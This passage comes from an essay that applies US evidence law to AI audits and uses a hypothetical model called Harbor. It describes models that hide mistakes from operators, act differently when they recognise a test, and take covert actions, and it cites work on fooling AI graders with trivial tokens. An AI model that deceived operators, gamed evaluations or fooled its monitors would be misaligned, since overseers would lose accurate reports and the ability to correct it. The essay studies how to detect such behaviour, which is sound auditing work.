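The main argument against acting now is that courts have seen few cases. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a January 2026 survey had encountered a deepfake challenge, although most respondents favored having a rule. Edward Cheng, a law professor, argues that no special rule is needed because, as fakes spread, jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own and will look to the person who presents them. Capra replies that many jurors would be fooled in the meantime, and that general distrust wouldn't help them separate genuine recordings from fake ones.

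Cheng's prediction is already true of transcripts. Anyone can type up a made-up conversation with a chatbot, so a transcript has always been only as credible as the people and records that support it.

### From recordings to chatbot transcripts

The 2025 and 2026 rulings in Capra's memo mostly concern video and audio, and none decides how to authenticate a chatbot transcript. A closer comparison is *United States v. Peterson* (2019), which involved screenshots of text messages. The defense wanted to show the jury how easily someone can fake a text. The Fourth Circuit held that the trial judge had properly excluded the demonstration because the defense had not tried to connect it to the messages in the case. A developer that typed up a fake Harbor conversation to discredit an auditor would be making the same kind of argument.

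Draft Rule 901(c) would be an awkward fit for transcripts. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, so the rule would cover a transcript that a forger had asked a chatbot to invent, but not the same transcript if the forger had typed it by hand. That distinction makes some sense for video, which used to be difficult to fake, but none for text. An audit procedure should apply to any fabricated transcript, however the forger made it.

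Brinsa reports that Capra has also proposed a list of facts that could support a challenger's first showing. Several apply well to transcripts, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Another, the proponent's known use of generative AI tools, would apply to every auditor of a language model.

### When a developer or an auditor alleges a fake

The draft's two steps work well when a developer calls an auditor's transcript fake. The developer can look up the request in its own logs by number and time. Finding a different reply, or no such request, should be enough for the first step. The auditor would then have to show that the transcript is more likely than not genuine, using the raw file, a hash published before the dispute, or an inspector's replay on trusted weights. The developer's log may be the false one, so the same tests should apply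 to it.

Some developers delete logs quickly to protect customers' privacy, so they may have no records to check. They could still ask an inspector to test whether the model was likely to produce the disputed words. But if a developer denies the transcript without offering any evidence, the denial gives readers no reason to discount the transcript.

The same procedure would be unfair to an auditor who doubts the developer's logs. The first step would require the auditor to produce evidence of fabrication, most of which would be on the developer's computers. A developer that had carefully rewritten its logs would be the hardest to challenge.

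If an important finding rests on the developer's logs, the developer should therefore have to provide evidence from the start that they are authentic. It could link the records in a hash chain, have an independent witness sign the latest hash, and let the auditor compare the number of requests. This takes little work if the developer sets it up before the test. After that, a specific discrepancy, such as two missing records or a hash that doesn't match, should be enough to require an explanation.

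Developers might worry that a hostile auditor would use challenges to make endless demands. Limiting challenges to specific discrepancies should prevent most of that. The penalty for failing to explain a discrepancy should also be modest. A log that the developer can't authenticate isn't necessarily fake, so the auditor should report it as the developer's unsupported account and base no finding on it alone.

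## Expert-witness tests applied to evaluation methods

Suppose Harbor's auditor has settled every question of identity. The hashes match, an inspector has replayed all the transcripts, and the auditor's log agrees with the developer's. Readers then know exactly what Harbor wrote, but the test still may not measure what the report says it measures.

An early American ruling on this problem, *Frye v. United States* (1923), involved a lie detector. James Frye, on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted an expert to testify that he had passed a deception test based on changes in blood pressure. Even perfect records of his blood pressure would have helped him only if blood pressure reveals lying. An appeals court upheld the judge's refusal to hear the expert because the test had not yet won enough recognition among physiologists and psychologists. Auditors now test whether AI models deceive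 people, and their methods raise the same doubt about whether what they measure reveals deception.

### From *Frye* to Rule 702

*Frye* required a scientific method to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field", as quoted in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026). Some states, including New York, still use this standard.

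The U.S. Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Published studies of patients had found no link, so the families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and a new analysis of the published data. The lower courts rejected this evidence for lack of general acceptance. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told judges to assess an expert's reasoning themselves, with five questions as a guide:

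1. Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
2. Have other specialists reviewed it, and has a journal published it?
3. What is its known or potential error rate?
4. Do any standards control how people carry it out?
5. Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

No single answer decides the matter. The families still lost, because the appeals court excluded their experts under the new approach too.

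*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) held that judges must also check the reliability of testimony from engineers and other experts with technical or practical knowledge. A tire had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. An expert inspected the tire by sight and touch, and blamed a defect because he didn't find at least two of the four signs of misuse he looked for. The tire was badly worn and had two poorly repaired punctures. The Supreme Court accepted that experts can learn something from inspecting tires this way, but held that the trial judge could reasonably find the method unreliable for deciding why this tire had failed. Similarly, an auditor might read 50 transcripts and declare from experience that a model is deceptive. That experience may be valuable, but the auditor has to explain how it justifies drawing that conclusion from those transcripts.

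Rule 702 now contains the main requirements. Since December 1, 2023, the party offering an expert has had to show the judge that the following are more likely than not true:

- The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

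The 2023 amendment added the standard of proof to the rule's text because, as Furman explains, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury. It also reworded the last requirement to focus on the expert's opinion, which must not go further than the method supports. In its note, the committee warned forensic experts who use subjective methods not to claim absolute certainty. Similarly, an auditor who finds no deception in 200 trials can report that result but can't certify that the model is honest.

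### A test for deception

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether Harbor deceives its operators, the businesses that deploy it. The auditor writes 200 conversations in which Harbor has given a manager a wrong figure and a later document reveals the mistake. The manager then asks whether everything Harbor told her was correct. A second model, called a grader, reads each reply and flags it if Harbor hides the mistake. The grader flags 10 replies, and the auditor reports that Harbor deceives its operators 5 percent of the time.

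The first *Daubert* question is whether any result could disprove the report's conclusion that Harbor was being deceptive. Harbor may instead have denied the mistake because it failed to notice it. The auditor can check by presenting the same figure as another assistant's work and asking Harbor whether it is correct. If Harbor finds the mistake there but denies it in its own work, deception becomes the better explanation. If Harbor misses it both times, the report's conclusion is wrong.

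Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked models neutral questions to find out what the models treated as true, then checked whether the models contradicted those answers under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A benchmark that counted only false statements would not have distinguished accuracy from honesty.

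### How wrong the 5 percent could be

The error rate has several sources, starting with chance. If 10 of 200 independent conversations contain a deceptive reply, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of deceptive replies is about 3 to 9 percent. That interval is too narrow if the conversations aren't independent. Suppose the auditor wrote only 20 stories and made ten versions of each by changing names and numbers. If all ten deceptive replies came from one story, the auditor has found one situation in which Harbor hides mistakes. The result is then 1 in 20 stories, and the interval widens to between 1 and 24 percent.

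The grader adds its own errors. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that models checking answers against a reference answer often accepted a reply consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". A grader looking for deception might be similarly swayed by an apologetic or confident tone.

If the auditor knows how often the grader errs, a simple formula can correct the result:

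true rate = (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*d* − *a*)

The corrected rate of deception is (*f* − *a*) ÷ (*d* − *a*), where *f* is the share of all replies the grader flags, *a* is the share of honest replies it flags by mistake, and *d* is the share of deceptive replies it catches. Suppose the grader flags 5 percent of all replies, catches 80 percent of deceptive ones, and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest ones. The corrected rate is then (5 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 3.8 percent. If the grader wrongly flags 4 percent of honest replies, the corrected rate drops to 1.3 percent. If it wrongly flags 5 percent, the corrected rate is zero, and every flag could be a false alarm.

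The auditor therefore has to measure the grader's error rate precisely. People might read 50 honest replies and find that the grader wrongly flagged one of them. That suggests a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, but the confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to above 10, so it could still be that Harbor deceived nobody. When a finding depends on a few flags, the simplest remedy is for people to read every flagged reply, plus a sample of the unflagged ones to look for deception the grader missed.

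### Standards, review and application to this model

No generally recognized standard controls how auditors test for deception. An auditor can partly make up for this by writing down the procedure before the test, including the definition of deception, the number of attempts and the rule for discarding faulty runs. The auditor should also record the grader's snapshot there, because a change in the grader between March and May could be mistaken for a change in Harbor.

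Peer review helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a test is valid. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences. Only about 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models' results. A reader should therefore ask what reviewers checked and whether anyone has repeated the work.

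*Kumho Tire* is most useful on the last requirement, that the auditor apply the method reliably to this model. A grader that performs well on other models' replies may do worse on Harbor's if Harbor tends to admit mistakes indirectly, so the auditor should measure the grader's errors on Harbor's replies. The test conversations also have to resemble the work that operators give Harbor, or the 5 percent figure will apply only to the scenarios the auditor made up.

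### Models that appear to recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the same weights still answer everyone, unlike when a provider detects an auditor's requests and sends them to a better model.

Suppose Harbor hides its mistakes in 1 percent of the conversations it treats as tests and in 10 percent of the others. If it treats 80 percent of the auditor's conversations as tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 2.8 percent. If it treats only 5 percent of real conversations as tests, the rate for operators will be about 9.6 percent. Better evidence of identity can't close this gap, because the tested model and the deployed one are the same, and the hash of the weights, the attestation and the replays would all be correct.

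*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can distinguish evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a human baseline scored 0.92. The models were asked directly, so the scores measure their ability to recognize tests, not how often they use it. Newer models are probably better at this, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

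Researchers have also found evidence that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being tested. Training reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent, but the researchers could not rule out that some of the drop came from the model recognizing tests more often.

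An auditor can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations, with the operators' permission, and checking whether a model can tell the tests from ordinary use. If Harbor's rate of deception rises as the tests become more realistic, the auditor should report the increase and treat the lowest figure with suspicion. An auditor with access to the weights can also try suppressing the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and rerun the test. This may change other behavior, so the results also need validation. If none of this is possible, the finding should cover only how Harbor behaves in the auditor's conversations.

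### Scoring watermarks against *Daubert*

Researchers have begun to score AI methods against these legal criteria. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) examines three methods of watermarking a model's text. KGW uses each token to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then makes the model favor one list when it chooses the next token. A detector looks for an unusually high number of favored tokens. Unigram uses the same two lists for every token. SynthID-Text, developed by Google, uses a more complicated scoring system. The study tested an open-source implementation of it, not the version Google runs.

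The researchers generated 30 short watermarked texts with each method. A small language model then reworded them, and the researchers kept the 846 versions that stayed close to the original meaning. They wanted an attack that a court would find hard to dismiss as tampering with evidence.

| Result | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks missed before any rewording | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
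| Reworded human texts wrongly flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |
| Detected watermarks lost after rewording | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 (98.3%) |
| Forensic readiness score, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

Tamim and Khan judged that all three methods pass on testability and peer review, fail on error rate and controlling standards, and partly meet the test of acceptance. They derived 12 criteria, worth up to five points each, from these tests and a digital forensics guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides an investigation into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. A method needs 40 points to count as conditionally ready for forensic use. It must also document its error rates, give repeatable results, and have a score that rarely rises when someone attacks the watermark.

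Unigram got exactly 40 points and met all three conditions, even though its detector missed the most watermarks and rewording the text removed every one it had found. The researchers present this as a limit of scoring by points. The condition on error rates adds to the problem because it only requires someone to document the rates, however high they are. An auditor who scores a deception test this way should set a maximum error rate that points elsewhere cannot offset.

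The removal rates are less certain than they look because the 41 reworded Unigram texts all came from the five texts in which the detector had found a watermark, just as ten of the auditor's conversations could come from one story. The texts were also only 50 tokens long, which gives a detector little data. Tamim and Khan's SynthID detector found 20 percent of watermarks in unaltered text, while a detector in earlier research they cite found 99.8 percent, falling to 49.8 percent after moderate rewording. Rewording does weaken detection, but how much depends heavily on the set-up. An error rate applies to a method under stated conditions, so a court or an auditor needs the rate for conditions like those of the case.

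### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, including one who relies on AI. It doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output alone, or through someone who only ran the system. The law firm Proskauer cites the committee's example of a patient who uses an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed a disease. Proposed Rule 707 would cover such cases.

In May 2025, the advisory committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The text would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

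The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings on the proposed rule and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, according to Furman. The American Association for Justice warned that the rule could burden routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage, Proskauer reports. Others feared that the cost of experts would favor richer parties. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported the rule's aims but wanted the committee to reject it, arguing that its wording would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

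Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case where a party had offered conclusions from generative AI without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee's May 2026 redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, requires notice to the other side, and "ordinarily" requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The committee chose to have specialists in AI and law examine the redraft at a symposium that fall instead of publishing it for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was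 more than three years from taking effect.

Before the October 2026 symposium, Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and defense lawyers, asked whether a trial could properly test admitted AI evidence with no expert to cross-examine (*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, treating an AI's statements as hearsay so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

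Rule 707 is still a draft. Law360 reports that concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI have stalled the work. The Standing Committee, which would have to approve any new publication, next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

If Rule 707 took effect, it would apply to only part of an AI audit. Harbor's replies in the deception test are the behavior under study, and nobody offers them as expert opinions. The grader's verdicts, however, are judgments that replies are deceptive. An auditor who testified about those verdicts would have to satisfy Rule 702. A party that offered the grader's score sheet without the auditor would probably have to satisfy Rule 707.

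### Whether validation studies can replace an expert

A validation study runs a method on cases with known answers and counts its mistakes. Some commenters on Rule 707 wanted courts to require an expert every time, while others thought unbiased validation studies could be enough. The committee has moved toward requiring experts. In a tentative note from late 2025, it expected that meeting the reliability standards without an expert would be "difficult" and sometimes impossible. By May 2026, the draft note described this as "ordinarily" impossible, though it still allowed for convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

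Both versions tell courts to reject, in most cases, the output of a system whose workings nobody can explain. The 2025 version would let a party overcome this problem by showing how developers trained the system and how rarely it errs. The 2026 version adds that the party should do this through an expert.

AI auditors must also choose between measured error rates and expert judgment. An automated test with a model as grader can produce a score and an error rate without anyone reading the transcripts. A human specialist can notice that a conversation is unrealistic or that a refusal leaves out the reason that matters, but may also be confident and wrong, like the tire expert in *Kumho Tire*. Few specialists can explain why a large model gave a particular answer, so requiring an explanation from one may make an audit seem more authoritative without adding much knowledge, and measured errors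 are better evidence than such an explanation.

But a validation study alone can't show that its results apply to the case at hand. In the draft note, the committee tells courts to ask whether the developer's data represent the relevant population, and whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. For Harbor, somebody has to judge whether a grader validated on customer-service conversations will work on financial ones, and whether the test looks too artificial. Readers also need someone who can answer questions about those judgments.

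An important new finding should therefore have both a validation study and a named expert who takes responsibility for applying it. Routine repeat tests need less. If Harbor's developer changes a filter and the auditor reruns an established test on the same kinds of request, the earlier validation may be enough. The expert should return if the model changes substantially or the result is surprising. This resembles the redraft's presumption in favor of an expert, but the exception is broader because auditors repeat the same test far more often than courts do.

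### Uneven screening and new methods

Courts have applied *Daubert* inconsistently. *Navigating Expert Reliability* (2000), by the law professor Michael Risinger, reviewed rulings from the years after the decision. It found that civil defendants usually succeeded when they challenged the reliability of a plaintiff's expert, while criminal defendants almost always failed when they challenged the government's. Tamim and Khan point to a 2009 National Research Council report, which found that courts had admitted bite-mark comparison and microscopic hair analysis for decades without adequate scientific validation. Critics can reasonably ask why auditors should adopt a test that did not prevent these problems.

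One reply is that the questions would have exposed the weakness of bite-mark evidence, but judges failed to ask them. The 2023 amendment is meant to correct part of this failure by making clear that the judge must decide. It can't ensure that judges are equally strict with both sides.

Audits could become uneven in a similar way. If Harbor does badly on the deception test, its developer has a strong reason to look for flaws in the grader. If Harbor does well, the developer has no such reason, and readers may never learn how much deception the grader missed. The auditor can correct for this by always publishing both the grader's false-alarm rate, which matters most when the audit finds deception, and its miss rate, which matters most when the audit finds none.

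Requiring general acceptance would also cause problems. Singh and Devi observe that AI systems develop faster than professional bodies can publish standards, and that forensic AI has no single professional consensus. A strict *Frye* test would probably exclude most deception tests, including good ones, and leave auditors with older benchmarks that people accept mainly because they are familiar. It could also admit bad methods if the relevant "field" consisted only of people who make their living from those methods.

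*Daubert* largely meets this objection by making acceptance one factor among five. A new test used by only one team can still have a control condition, a measured error rate and a written procedure. Acceptance should count for more when it comes from outside the group that built the test, such as from psychologists who study lying in people or from statisticians.

Some new methods will fail even this flexible standard. A judge would exclude their results from a jury trial, but an auditor can publish them as exploratory and describe what validation is missing. A sign that Harbor hides its mistakes may be enough to justify more testing but far from enough to justify publishing a rate. The auditor should keep exploratory results out of the summary and any score, because many readers will read nothing else.

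## Notice, challenge and penalties: what courts have that audits lack

In court, each side has an opponent with a reason to look for flaws in its evidence. A favorable AI audit may have nobody in that position. This difference leads to a serious objection to using the rules of evidence for AI audits:

1. Courts can safely set a low standard for authentication because an opponent can attack the evidence after the judge admits it.
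2. An audit usually has no such opponent.
3. An audit that copies the standard without the opponent therefore gives weak assurance.

### What happens after a judge admits an exhibit

A judge who admits a doubtful exhibit can rely on several protections:

- **Notice.** The opponent often learns before the trial what the other side will offer, and has time to prepare.
- **Discovery.** Before a civil trial, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath.
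- **Cross-examination.** At the trial, the opponent can question the witnesses in front of the people who will decide the case.
- **Perjury.** A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters can go to federal prison for up to five years.
- **A neutral judge.** Someone with no stake in the result can order a party to produce its records, and can punish it for destroying them.

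In *Daubert*, the U.S. Supreme Court called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions "the traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence".

These protections can fail, as they did with Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Massachusetts state laboratory that had tested the cocaine in *Melendez-Diaz*. For years she reported results for samples she hadn't tested. She testified in many trials, but cross-examination didn't expose the fraud. Her supervisors began to restrict her work after learning in 2011 that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out. The state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug cases in 2017.

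Most evidence is never challenged at trial, since more than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas. But a prosecutor who expects a challenge still has a reason to fix a weak exhibit. The first premise is therefore mostly right, although having an opponent reduces the risk of a low standard without removing it. Dookhan's case suggests that good custody records can reveal problems that cross-examination misses.

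### When a signed statement should be enough

Much of the evidence about a closed model consists of signed statements by its developer. *Melendez-Diaz* can help an auditor decide how far to rely on them. The laboratory's certificates in that case gave only the result, so the defense didn't know which tests the analysts had run or how much judgment the results required. The Court held 5–4 that prosecutors could not use the certificates in place of the analysts' testimony. It rejected the argument that scientific testing is too neutral to need questioning, reasoning that an analyst may feel pressure to help whoever asked for the test.

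Two years later, in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the Court held that testimony from a substitute witness wasn't enough. The analyst who had signed a blood-alcohol report was on unpaid leave for reasons the prosecution didn't explain, and the colleague who testified instead hadn't performed or watched the test.

Both decisions rest on a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses, which doesn't apply to civil cases or audits. But the reason for questioning the analyst applies at least as strongly to a developer that vouches for its own product.

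In *Melendez-Diaz*, the Court distinguished certifying a copy of an existing record, which a clerk may do, from writing a new statement to serve as evidence. Harbor's developer could similarly certify that its deployment log shows a new system prompt on April 1. But if the developer writes that the new prompt "did not affect safety", it is stating a conclusion, and the auditor needs to question whoever reached it.

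The Court also approved of simple "notice-and-demand" laws. Under these laws, the prosecution gives notice that it plans to use a certificate, and the analyst has to appear only if the defendant asks in time. An audit contract could easily copy this procedure. The developer would send its statement with the underlying records and the name of the engineer who did the work, and the auditor would have two weeks to ask for an interview.

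A signed statement should be enough for a routine fact if it describes a record that already existed, the auditor had a real chance to question the signer, and no other evidence contradicts it. The claim that the public product runs the same weights the auditor tested should require more than a signed statement, because every finding about that product depends on it.

### Who would challenge an audit

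Some audits do have an opponent. If the March test had gone badly, Harbor's developer would have had the motive, records and money to dispute it. Favorable findings can also attract critics, as happened when users compared Meta's downloadable Llama 4 Maverick with the version on LMArena. Those users had the weights, but critics of a closed model can't demand the developer's logs or question its engineers, and most can only send requests through the API.

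The developer's terms of service may restrict even that. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers in their study had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products. Cohere also had the second-highest transparency score, so a company can publish a lot about its models while limiting outsiders' freedom to check what it publishes.

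Five of the six restrictions depend on how a company interprets its own clause. A university researcher may never have trouble with one, but a competitor has more reason to worry. Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's July 2025 decision to cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause; press reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. Competitors are among the few outsiders with both the skill and the motive to act as opponents.

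Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for benchmarking done in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Barring commercial purposes would exclude competitors and perhaps paid auditors. The notice should come after the test but before publication, because a provider that knows about a test in advance could treat the test's requests differently. A safe harbor would protect outside testers, but it wouldn't give them access to anything inside the company.

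The second premise is therefore right about the findings that matter most here, which are favorable findings about closed models.

### Whether weak assurance follows

Suppose 100 developers each claim to serve the version that an auditor tested. All 100 claims meet the low standard for authentication, but 20 are false. If opponents expose 15 of the false claims, 5 of the remaining 85 are false, or about 6 percent. Without opponents, the share stays at 20 percent.

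An inspector who found the same 15 false claims would get the same result as the opponents. The conclusion therefore holds for an audit that rests on the developer's word, but not for one where someone else can check the claim. For example, anyone can compare the hash of open weights with the hash in a report, and that check is just as good if nobody has a motive to dispute the result.

Audits of closed models could include a second team whose only task is to find errors in the first team's favorable findings. The second team would have the same access as the first, and auditors would include its unresolved objections in the report. This would cost more, and the second team might go easy on colleagues it expects to work with again. Paying the team the same amount whatever it finds, and publishing its objections in full, would help.

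The auditor should also apply a higher standard than a judge. A judge asks whether a reasonable juror could accept that an exhibit is genuine. An auditor has no jury to pass the question to, so they should be personally satisfied that the tested model is the deployed one, after looking for evidence that it isn't.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an auditor had to take on trust.

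| Level | What the audit involves | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit, mainly of particular systems, that relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
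| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller examination of the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Verification strong enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The lack of an opposing party matters most at AAL-1, where a developer could supply the wrong version of the model and the auditor might have no way to find out. It would matter much less at AAL-4, because the auditor could rule that out without an opposing party. Until AAL-4 is feasible, an audit report should state its level and list the facts that the auditor accepted from the developer without checking.

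Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to make auditors more like neutral judges. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry, and standard contract terms would stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. Developers would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, which resembles notice in court. Users who rely on a finding would have no similar chance to object before publication.

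### METR inside Anthropic

Two developers began giving outsiders deeper access in late 2026. The first, Anthropic, announced "employee-like access" for some staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

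*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, sets out the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they need special approval to see details of the models' architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into them, but METR can state publicly how much access it had.

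This comes much closer to discovery than ordinary API testing does. Another evaluator, SecureBio, had earlier shown that written questions can also work. For a trial review of Anthropic's chemical and biological risks, SecureBio received an unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic then answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

METR has disagreed with Anthropic. In a review published on October 20, it accepted that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models had been low in July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards, and doubted that the company's methods would have reliably detected a high risk. METR did the review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic redacted nothing.

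Redaction mattered more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier that year, four companies gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, except where that report indicated otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

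The table of redacted evidence resembles a privilege log, the list a party provides when it withholds documents from its opponent in a lawsuit. The opponent can ask a judge to decide whether the party is entitled to withhold them. METR can tell readers that evidence is missing, but it can't ask anyone neutral to decide whether the redactions are justified.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too little independence, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR did criticize Anthropic in October, which is evidence that it isn't too friendly to object. The complaint about authority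 is harder to answer because, unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government examiner, Anthropic can end its voluntary arrangement with METR.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces much of the detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One assessment concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

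| Assessor | Main question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Did the model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
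| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests measure deception and similar behavior? | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Can an analysis of a model's internal activity help OpenAI monitor and correct its training? | Model internals |

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI improve on those in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), whose contract extracts required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Apollo can now publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that its team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits of its work.

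The conditions are tighter for Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes. This committee is the closest the arrangement has to a neutral judge, but it belongs to the organization that controls OpenAI.

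The rule on using what OpenAI employees tell Apollo is stricter than a court's. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In a US lawsuit, an opponent can generally use an employee's statement about their own work against the employer, even if the employer disagrees with it. The stricter rule protects OpenAI from a junior employee's mistake, but it also makes candid remarks harder to use.

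Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the program falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

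*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the assessor finds that the public model isn't the tested one, users keep relying on results from a different model during the delay, so the assessor should be able to suspend the earlier finding immediately.

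### Whether assessors can check the served weights

According to Mowshowitz, the first assessments by the embedded assessors at OpenAI focus on models during training and internal use, and the resources OpenAI lists don't include the computers that answer customers. Transluce describes no procedure for comparing the models it examines with those the public uses. Apollo may examine a genuine checkpoint and reach a sound conclusion about it, but readers would still need other evidence that customers are getting the same weights.

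METR's broader access at Anthropic might let it look up which snapshot is in service. That would be better than relying on a public model name, but METR would still be reading Anthropic's own record. To verify the record, METR would have to compute the hash on the serving computers or replay a sample of customers' answers. Neither check is among the powers that 春夏冬 describes.

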